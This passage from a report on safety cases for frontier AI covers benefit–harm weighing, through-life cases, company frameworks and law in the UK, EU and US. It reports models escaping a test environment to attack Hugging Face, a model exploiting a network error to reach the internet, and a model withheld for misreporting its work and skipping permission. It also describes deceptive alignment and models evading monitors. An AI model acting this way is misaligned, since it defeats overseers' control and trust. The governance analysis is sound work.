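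None of the examples covers the whole argument, from testing a model to judging who gains and who loses. The BIG argument therefore gives developers a place to record how they weighed benefits against harms, but little help in weighing them. Habli and colleagues themselves say that case studies of real systems are urgently needed.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to weigh

For a frontier model, Habli and colleagues adapt the inability, control and trustworthiness arguments of Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, and apply them to each dangerous capability in turn. But they hold that safety depends on context, and developers of general-purpose models rarely specify the context of use. They would therefore have the developer show with high confidence that the model does not do things that are worrying whatever the setting, such as hiding its behaviour during tests. The risks of a particular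 use would be assessed once its setting is known.

Even a capability threshold depends on assumptions about the world outside the model. Habli and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind definition that refers to a model significantly helping a non-expert develop known biological threats. Such help would cause harm only if the non-expert also had hostile intentions and the necessary resources.

Benefits are also difficult to measure. The triage assistant's benefit is the number of patients who reached care in time, which can be compared with the number for the phone line. A general-purpose model may save one person ten minutes on a letter and help another learn Spanish, and no single trial can add up such gains. Porter and colleagues expect that, even for a specific use, there will sometimes be little to compare a new system with because the old arrangement left no records.

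The company that sells a general-purpose model usually has the most data on how people use it, and a strong reason to present its benefits favourably. A drug company has the same incentive, but the FDA requires substantial evidence that its drug has the claimed effect on a particular disease. A regulator could ask an AI developer for similar evidence on a few important uses, though this would leave out most uses.

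Net expected benefit is a poor basis for decisions when the harms may be rare and irreversible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model saves 50 million people £20 worth of time each per year, a total of £1 billion, but also creates a 1 in 10 chance each year of an attack that kills 2,000 people. The expected harm is 200 deaths a year, or about £450 million at the value HSE uses for preventing a death, so a regulator who relied on net expected benefit would approve the model.

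Under HSE's criterion for major industrial sites, the attack would be 500 times too frequent even if it killed only 50 people. The criterion was not written for AI, but the comparison shows that adding up small conveniences can seem to justify a risk far above what regulators tolerate elsewhere. HSE also holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

### What developers and the EU count

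On Habli and colleagues' account, the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to assess whether safeguards match the danger, without weighing the value of a model's uses. They write that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals almost exclusively with misuse and with models that deceive their developers. They describe Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring safeguards that grow with the potential risk.

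Competition can loosen these rules. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors has a similar effect. A company might argue that the public benefits when a careful developer stays ahead, but it would need evidence for this, as for any other claimed benefit.

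The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary commitments on safety and security. Under Commitment 4, which covers release decisions, companies specify criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determine whether the model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. The commitment's wording, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, does not mention benefits, although they are part of the code's purpose, since its objectives include promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI.

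Leaving benefits out of the release decision prevents a company from using its own optimistic forecasts to excuse a dangerous model. But it also means that a useful model and a nearly useless one receive the same treatment if they carry the same risk. The FDA, by contrast, approves a risky drug only if it does enough good.

### Severe harms as limits

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give a formula for net benefit within limits. RADE stands for "risk-adjusted deployment efficiency", and it applies to a whole system, including its rules for when to look up evidence, call a stronger model or pass a request to a person. Abbas and colleagues separate failures that have a defensible price, such as wasted staff time, from those that people can only rank by severity, such as a serious clinical error. The net value per request is:

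RADE = U − λ × C

U is the expected value of the requests that the system completes correctly. C is the expected cost of computing, retries, human review and the failures that have a price, and λ converts this cost into the same unit as U. For each severe type of failure k, the system also has to meet a separate condition:

p(k) ≤ ε(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of that failure per request, and ε(k) is the limit. C excludes severe harms, which Abbas and colleagues describe as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade", so extra convenience cannot make up for them.

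They subtract costs instead of dividing by them because a ratio favours systems that do very little cheaply. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. A system that answers 20% of requests correctly at $0.01 per request has a ratio of 20, while one that answers 90% correctly at $0.10 per request has a ratio of 9. But the net value per request is $0.19 for the first system and $0.80 for the second.

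For the triage assistant, each unnecessary appointment would be given a price, while false reassurance would have to stay within a limit. The interpreters' pay would count as a cost, so the health service could look for a cheaper way to stay within the limit, but it could not exceed the limit to save money.

Abbas and colleagues want the limits to hold for every affected group, and for requests that earn the operator little as well as those that earn it a lot. It is not obvious how to define the groups. Habli and colleagues point out that legal lists of protected characteristics are often too coarse to reveal small sets of people whom a system treats unfairly. But finer groups require more evidence. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 serious cases without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%, so testing 20 groups separately would take about 6,000.

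Someone has to set the prices and limits, and the operator benefits if they are lenient. Abbas and colleagues suggest that regulators, independent third parties or the communities at risk should have a say, and that operators should at least publish and justify the figures. They would also use limits by default for harms to people who never accepted the risk. Setting a limit still involves a trade-off. A regulator that allows one severe error in 1,000 requests, when one in 10,000 was possible, has accepted some harm in exchange for lower costs or a more useful system. But the regulator can make that choice before a particular company is waiting for approval.

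Abbas and colleagues have not tested RADE on a real system, and they warn that a good score does not show that a harm is acceptable. For general-purpose models, a limit on failures per request also does not limit the total. If a model handles a billion requests a day, a limit of one severe failure per 10 million requests would still allow 100 severe failures a day. A regulator would also need to limit the total harm per year, and to check that limit again as the number of users grew.

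## Keeping the case current from training to withdrawal

Most claims in a safety case need to be checked again as conditions change. For example, a limit on the harm a language model may cause each year is of little use unless somebody rechecks whether the model stays within it as the number of users grows. Engineers therefore keep a through-life case, which they begin at design, revise whenever the system or its surroundings change, and close only when they have withdrawn the system. Feakins and colleagues consider this a defining feature of the method. They cite the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who complained in 2008 about "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that nobody opens again after approval.

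### What the developer argues at each stage

Buhl and colleagues wanted AI companies to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. By development they meant designing, training and fine-tuning a model and adding its safeguards. A developer with a through-life case has to defend a series of decisions:

| Stage | Decision | What the developer has to argue |
|---|---|---|
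| Design | Whether to build this kind of model | The chosen data and architecture create no hazard that another choice would avoid |
| Training | Whether to start or continue a run | The model cannot do serious harm while it trains, and the training does not reward harmful behaviour |
| Internal use | Whether staff may work with the model | The model is safe with the access that staff give it |
| Release | Whether outsiders may use it | The model is safe for the stated users and uses |
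| After release | Whether it may stay in use | The argument still holds for what users and attackers do now |
| Withdrawal | How to end its use | No copy remains in use, and whatever depended on the model is safe without it |

An early decision can determine which safety arguments a developer can make later. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a new architecture that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read. They want managers to consider this risk before building the model. A developer that waited until release could no longer rely on monitoring the model's reasoning and would already have paid for the training.

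The risk depends on what a model can access as well as how many people use it. Few people use a model internally, but they may connect it to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. Evidence that the model is safe for a customer typing into a chat window does little to show that an agent with that kind of access is safe.

Withdrawing a model takes more than switching it off, because its faults can survive in later models if developers used it to write their training data or grade their answers. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI proposed guidelines in September 2026 under which a training team should be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model, meaning one that does not behave as its developer intended, so that it can undo the effects.

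### What reopens the case

A change in the model or its surroundings usually damages one part of the argument first. In a safety case about hacking, it might do so like this:

| Event | Example | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The developer connects the model to software that searches for security flaws | Test scores from before the connection |
| A new user group | Professional programmers start using a model meant for schools | The assumption that any attacker is a non-expert |
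| An incident | The model attacks a computer system without instructions | The claim that it will not do so |
| A new way around the safeguards | A jailbreak spreads online | The measured time it takes to defeat the safeguards |

The invented example of novices misusing an AI assistant shows how a small change may invalidate a safety case. The limit was 10 additional expected deaths a year, and the estimate with safeguards was 6.5, based on the red team spending three days on evasion for each day's worth of answers. Suppose a new jailbreak cuts the three days to two. A third of a novice's time is then useful instead of a quarter, so 12 months with the protected assistant are equivalent to four months with an unprotected one. The five most persistent novices each have a 0.2% chance of killing 1,000 people, which makes 10 expected deaths. The 15 who try for four months add at least 1.5. Subtracting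 the one death expected without the assistant leaves at least 10.5, so the safety claim is now false even though nobody has changed the model.

Many industries also review their cases at fixed intervals because some changes are too gradual to count as events. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a commitment that combines scheduled and event-driven reviews. Under EU rules, OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

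### Indicators, alerts and partly automated updates

Rechecking a full safety case by hand after every event would be slow, so *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that would do part of the work. The idea comes from self-driving cars, for which the safety standard UL 4600 recommends safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement linked to a claim in the safety case, with a limit beyond which the claim is in doubt. The paper shows how this could work with the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues.

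In the example of the novices, the indicator could be the number of days the red team needs to obtain a day's worth of answers. The claim about expected deaths holds at three days and fails at two, so the developer might set the alert at two and a half. When a new test result falls below that threshold, the software alerts the people responsible and marks the claim, and every claim that depends on it, for review. It could also repeat the calculation with the new figure. People would then decide whether to repair the safeguards, narrow the claim or restrict access to the model.

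The updates can be only partly automatic, because the software cannot judge whether the calculation is still the right one. If news of the jailbreak also led twice as many novices to try, the recalculated figure would be too low unless somebody raised the estimate of attempts. No indicator tracks an attack that nobody thought of. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument still has to be correct, particularly for the most severe risks. A developer can learn from a slowly rising number of small failures, but an indicator that moves only after a catastrophe cannot help prevent it.

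### Do AI safety cases start too late?

Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier AI begin with a finished model. The framework by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, for example, applies to a "deployment window", and mentions only in passing that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Feakins and colleagues think this approach separates stages that depend on one another and has misled other researchers, such as Bowen and colleagues, who took a safety case to be a single document, after which "testing can stop". In military engineering, by contrast, safety work continues until the equipment is withdrawn.

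Their alternative is a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context. The argument then covers two hazardous events. One is the model giving users material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own. For each event, the diagram has separate goals for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards:

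| | Weapons capabilities | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Filter dangerous material out of the training data; train the model not to reveal what it still learned | Train the model so that its written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers; examine its internal workings for awareness of being tested |
| Deployment | Give the model written rules; verify users before granting access | Have another model oversee it |
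| After release | Monitor its output for weapons material | Monitor its reasoning for signs that it is unfaithful |

The diagram makes it harder to forget an early stage, because a developer with nothing to put under data filtering would see the gap before training, while there is still time to change the data. But the figures are placeholders, such as "an X% decrease" in harmful output compared with earlier models, and nothing specifies how large X must be. One goal is only that examining the model increased the researchers' understanding of its awareness. This is too weak for its place in the argument, because better understanding reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it.

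The diagram also shows a limit of the comparison with aircraft. An engineer can calculate the strength of a wing before anyone flies it, but developers find out what data filtering or a training method achieved by measuring the finished model, so most of the diagram's evidence is still test results. For language models, a through-life case currently improves on a single test at the end mostly by adding earlier and more frequent tests and a record of why the developer made each choice.

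The objection fits the early inability arguments best and is less convincing against later work. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), published by AISI, discusses how developers could use safety cases to demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and sets out open research questions. One of these concerns development, asking how far current training methods encourage deceptive behaviour. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper covers development and risk assessment, but in too little detail for them. The debate sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues also rests mainly on how the developer trains the model, and Feakins and colleagues cite it as possible evidence in their own diagram.

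They also object that Hilton and colleagues would write a separate "pretraining safety case", and so lose sight of the whole. This seems a smaller problem. A company has to decide whether to start training long before it can have evidence about release, and it needs an argument for that decision. Separate cases become dangerous when a later team doesn't know what an earlier one assumed. For example, the pretraining case might rely on the training data containing no papers about dangerous viruses, and the team that fine-tunes the model might then add a library of medical journals. A shared diagram where both teams could see the assumption would prevent this mistake, even if each team wrote its own part.

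### How OpenAI came to ask for a case before training

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High threshold needed safeguards before release, and only a model at the Critical threshold needed them during development, regardless of release plans. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models caused serious harm before release when they broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the models were trying to complete a task.

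Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures. The reporters had seen messages containing the warnings.

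After the attack, OpenAI paused its models in research systems where they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company reversed the usual burden of proof by keeping its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model behaved as intended.

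IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that, in a further incident on 20 September, a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, during that pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The fullest account of the procedure is in a Chinese report by Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

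1. The training team writes an argument that covers how it trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
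4. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.
5. Internal oversight bodies can read the argument, and auditors get enough access to check it.

The guidelines also require the company to immediately begin pausing every affected run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express adds that teams should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which this blocks further progress. That would work much like the indicators of Cârlan and colleagues, except that crossing the limit would stop the training as well as reopen the document.

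The vetoes are a stronger check than the 2025 framework, under which the company's leadership could reject an advisory group's recommendations. A run now needs every reviewer's agreement. But the reviewers all hold senior posts in a company that earns money by releasing models, and the two employees who gave the warning before July would have had no veto. The dissent report does give warnings like theirs a formal channel and requires somebody to answer them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

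OpenAI requires this documentation to present a structured argument, but describes a full safety case as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but still not enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it. This makes sense for a through-life case, since a blocked attempt is evidence against the claim that the model behaves as intended.

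The guidelines apply only to reinforcement-learning runs, but the July attack began in a test, which a case for each training run would not necessarily have covered.

### The process in use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a wider process that covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and that the new requirements slow its releases. The internal advisory group "may" review the company's decisions, and the board committee may oversee them. Optional review is weaker than a veto, and the wording leaves open which decisions the board committee sees.

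Earlier safety cases for AI had little evidence that a developer could stop a model quickly and would be willing to do so. OpenAI now has some evidence for both. According to IT之家, a central control can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, without relying on each research team to build its own off switch. The 11-day pause shows that the company will interrupt costly work after an incident. Neither the control nor the pause shows that OpenAI will notice the next problem in time. In November, OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations assess models during training and internal use, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

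The clearest example of a model being held back is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was more often dishonest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. She said it also did worse at getting permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. A claim that the model was at least as safe as the previous version would therefore have been false.

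The decision is weaker evidence of a working safety process than it looks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to withhold an assistant that misreports its own work. The process will face a harder test when safety reviewers want to withhold a model that customers want. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model, and the safety cases for those models will have to explain whether the withheld model's faults came from that base or from later training.

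### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine of the companies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only nine said when or how often they would test their models, so some of the companies could not say when they would find out that they should stop.

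METR counted Anthropic among the eight because of a policy that the company has since replaced. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), that policy called for an "affirmative case" on the risk that a model pursues its own aims. In it, Anthropic would identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members.

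The 2026 policy relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its models and the measures against them. A report can cover several models and be updated as they change, which suits a through-life case. However, Anthropic now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, so it could conclude in a report that the risk is too high without being obliged to stop.

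Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework sets capability thresholds for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment. The company draws up a response plan only once a model reaches an alert threshold, so the process depends on tests that detect the capability in time. OpenAI's guidelines avoid that dependence by asking for an argument before any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

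The two companies also differ in who has to agree. At OpenAI, any senior reviewer can stop a run alone. At Google DeepMind, the plan goes for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The company can therefore choose which council decides.

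## Where the law already asks for a case

AI companies can change their internal rules on who must approve a model, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it narrowed its promise to pause, but they cannot change a law themselves. Neither the European Union nor California, New York or Illinois makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept a safety case before releasing a language model, but some existing laws come close. These laws differ in whether the company must argue that its system is safe enough or only disclose its precautions, who reads the result, whether anyone can refuse the release, and whether benefits count.

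| Rules | Argument or disclosure | Reader | Can release be refused? | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health software in England | Argument | The organisation that buys it, sometimes NHS England | The buyer can refuse | Suppliers of note-taking tools must show them |
| Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | Argument | The government | Yes | Only as safer roads |
| The most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Argument, for companies that follow the Code of Practice | The European Commission | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No |
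| Frontier models in California and New York | Disclosure | State authorities and the public | No | No |
| Frontier models in Illinois | Disclosure, with a compulsory audit | An independent auditor as well | No | No |

### Health software in England

The English health service's standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require safety cases for software used in care, including software built on a language model. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals, GP practices and care providers that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, both standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018. Manufacturers must manage clinical risk, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents, including a safety case report and a hazard log.

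There are two cases because neither organisation knows enough to write the whole argument. The manufacturer of a note-taking tool can test how often the tool leaves out a patient's allergy, but only the GP practice knows whether its doctors read the notes before saving them.

Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, organisations that provide public health care only have to "have regard to" the standards, so they must take them into account but may depart from them for good reason. In *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, though, NHS England tells developers that compliance is "legally required". Manufacturers come under the standards indirectly. According to NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160*, DCB0160 directs health organisations to make sure, when they buy a system, that its manufacturer complies with DCB0129.

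Parliament has since strengthened the Act, whose wording has been "must comply" since July 2025. Since February 2026 the Act has also allowed the duty to extend to IT providers. NHS England says the weaker duty still applies to the current versions, but future revisions are likely to use the new powers. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

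AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and write it up, show how the standards apply to a language model. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, an organisation that adopts one should write a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. The hazards include notes that omit or misstate critical information or arrive late. Staff have to approve the output before anyone acts on it. The organisation should also collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and check that the tool works for patients with different accents. A pilot may last up to four months and does not exempt the supplier from these requirements.

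It is hard to keep the tool within the use that its safety case covers. A tool that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is. A doctor can also type an instruction that makes a summarising tool recommend a treatment, perhaps without realising that this goes beyond its intended purpose. NHS England requires suppliers to build in safeguards against this. The safety case depends on how well those safeguards work, as does the safety case of a developer trying to stop jailbreaks.

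A triage tool is harder to justify than a note-taking tool. Patients using the hypothetical triage assistant would act on its advice without a clinician reading it first, and that review is the main control in the note-taking guidance. The manufacturer's case would need much stronger test results to make up for its absence. The health service's own case would have to cover what happens around the assistant, for example whether patients it sends to a doctor can get an appointment in time.

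How the organisation buys the software determines who reads these cases. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes a supplier standard under which its Clinical Safety Group assesses the documents and issues a "Clinical Authority to Release", which is close to a regulator's acceptance. The national registry of note-taking tools provides a much weaker check, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks". NHS England endorses none of the suppliers and leaves each NHS organisation to judge the evidence. The registry also calls for evidence that a tool has brought benefits in the kind of NHS setting proposed, so a buyer can consider benefits alongside the safety documents.

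Many organisations seem not to do the required work at all. Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* cites research which found that three out of four digital tools that influence patient care in a typical NHS trust do not demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements, though the tools may still be safe. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers consistently said the means of enforcing the standards were insufficient, but they wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, with stricter demands for high-risk products.

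NHS England also concedes that the standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI. Manufacturers now update software in short cycles instead of designing and delivering it once, and the focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes into use. Researchers proposed partly automated updates to safety cases for frontier AI because of the same problem.

### Self-driving vehicles

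UL 4600, an American safety standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of a self-driving product to write a safety case and lists hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address. It does not specify how safe the vehicle must be, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", or for safer roads overall. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The scheme depends on detailed regulations made under the Act.

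The comparison with a careful driver is easier to apply than a limit on absolute risk, because Britain has decades of accident records for human drivers. The comparison also excludes most benefits, so a car that crashed more often than a careful driver would fail it even if the car gave blind people more independence. General-purpose language models have no equivalent of the careful driver, which is one reason the rules for them are vaguer.

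### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. These providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold.

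The Code of Practice spells out how a company can meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Companies that sign it write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, which has five main parts:

- A description of the model, including how the company trained it, how it differs from other models and how the company expects people to use it.
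- The reasons for proceeding, which include a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the company reached its decision.
- The evidence, including the risks identified, the estimates and test results, and the safeguards with their limitations.
- Reports from independent evaluators, if there are any, or the company's reasons for not using them.
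- Changes that the model may bring to systemic risk more widely, for example if people find its reasoning harder to read than that of earlier models.

The reasons for proceeding amount to a short safety case. The company makes a claim, supports it with evidence and lists the circumstances that would defeat it. If the claim depends on a jailbreak taking three days, for example, the company should state this so that a reader a year later knows to ask whether it is still true. The main weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can more easily check whether the model meets those criteria than whether the criteria are strict enough.

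The company normally sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. It does not need the AI Office's approval before release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

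Of the British regimes Cullen described, this is closest to the one for manufacturers who handled dangerous substances. The regulator could send back their safety cases but did not formally accept them. The comparison is not reassuring for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

### State laws in the United States

No US federal law requires a safety case for a frontier model, and an executive order of June 2026 only set up voluntary testing. Several states have acted instead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine state bills, international texts and company proposals up to June 2026. All of them ask developers to assess and reduce their models' risks, and to write and publish a safety framework, which may be redacted.

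California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to explain how they set thresholds and handle risks, but not to show that a particular model's remaining risk is acceptable. CSIS describes the laws as requiring disclosure of "basic due diligence measures". A court or journalist can still use the published framework to compare what a company promised with what it did.

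The state laws also cover fewer harms than the EU rules. Their thresholds are high, at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU includes damage to infrastructure, the environment and people's rights. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, and California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. This matters because the employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face attack were in the best position to challenge a safety argument.

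The states disagree most about outside checks. The first version of RAISE required independent evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Developers under both laws only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, though California's governor signed separate laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Illinois went further with S.B. 315, which requires independent audits every year from 2028. An auditor there will find it easier to establish whether a company followed its framework than whether following it makes a model safe, because nobody has to write an argument connecting the two.

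CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals failed and that the ones closest to existing industry practice became law. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement. If legislators continue to write company practice into law, they could require developers to document the safety of training runs, as OpenAI says it now does.

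### One framework for two laws

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the new legal requirements. The document serves as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in force, so comparing the two shows what the law added.

The most obvious addition is a much lower threshold for harm. The new framework covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which includes many disasters too small for the Preparedness Framework.

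The second addition is manipulation. The Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, but the new framework has to cover the use of models to distort public opinion or interfere with elections, because the EU treats this as a systemic risk. OpenAI has defined three tiers of capability for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release will deal with most of this risk better than tests beforehand. That may be right, since propaganda campaigns depend on many accounts acting together. But relying on monitoring means the company can say little before release about why the risk is acceptable.

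The tiers for loss of control show how hard it is to write a criterion for a model that may deceive its testers. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations and under heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. A Tier 2 model might therefore also evade the tests meant to identify it as Tier 2.

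OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Both practices put the burden of proof on the company, as a safety case should.

If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. This follows the EU Code closely. The framework refers to the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, but sets no limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI does not consider the model's benefits in the decision. Outside experts "may" contribute but don't have to, so the reasoning can remain internal until the AI Office reads it.

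OpenAI reviews its model reports every six months, but it can skip updating a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception is sensible only if the new model replaces the old one. If customers keep using both, the older model's report may be out of date while people still depend on it. The first exception does not cover changes outside the model, such as a new jailbreak, unless OpenAI catches them through its separate duty to update the report when the basis for its decision has been materially undermined.

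The framework also identifies the duty holders. A subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for compliance in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. The board can do so only if the teams that train and test the models tell it what they know. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States.

### The position in the United Kingdom

Britain has used safety cases for longer than any of these jurisdictions has regulated AI, and AISI is one of the main centres of research on writing them for frontier models, but as of 1 December 2026 no British law required frontier developers to produce one. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Developers told a Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that developers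 used different thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

The gaps the committee listed included the lack of legal powers to see the models or stop an unsafe release, and the lack of compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before release. It recommended a bill to fill them. The government has so far relied mostly on persuasion. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, tells developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* asks companies to be transparent and offers them independent evaluation by AISI.

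The legislation closest to requiring a safety case is a government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not yet become law. Commentators disagree about what it would allow. Miller, in *Cyber security*, says it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by losing control of an AI agent, while Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies and test their models. Neither describes a duty to make a case for a model's safety before release.

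The gap also affects the health service. The manufacturer of a note-taking tool has to write a safety case for a product whose most important part may be another company's language model. The manufacturer can test the model's summaries, but it may know little about the training data or changes in the next version. British law does not require the model's developer to supply a safety argument that the manufacturer could build on.

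## How a regulator reviews a case and decides

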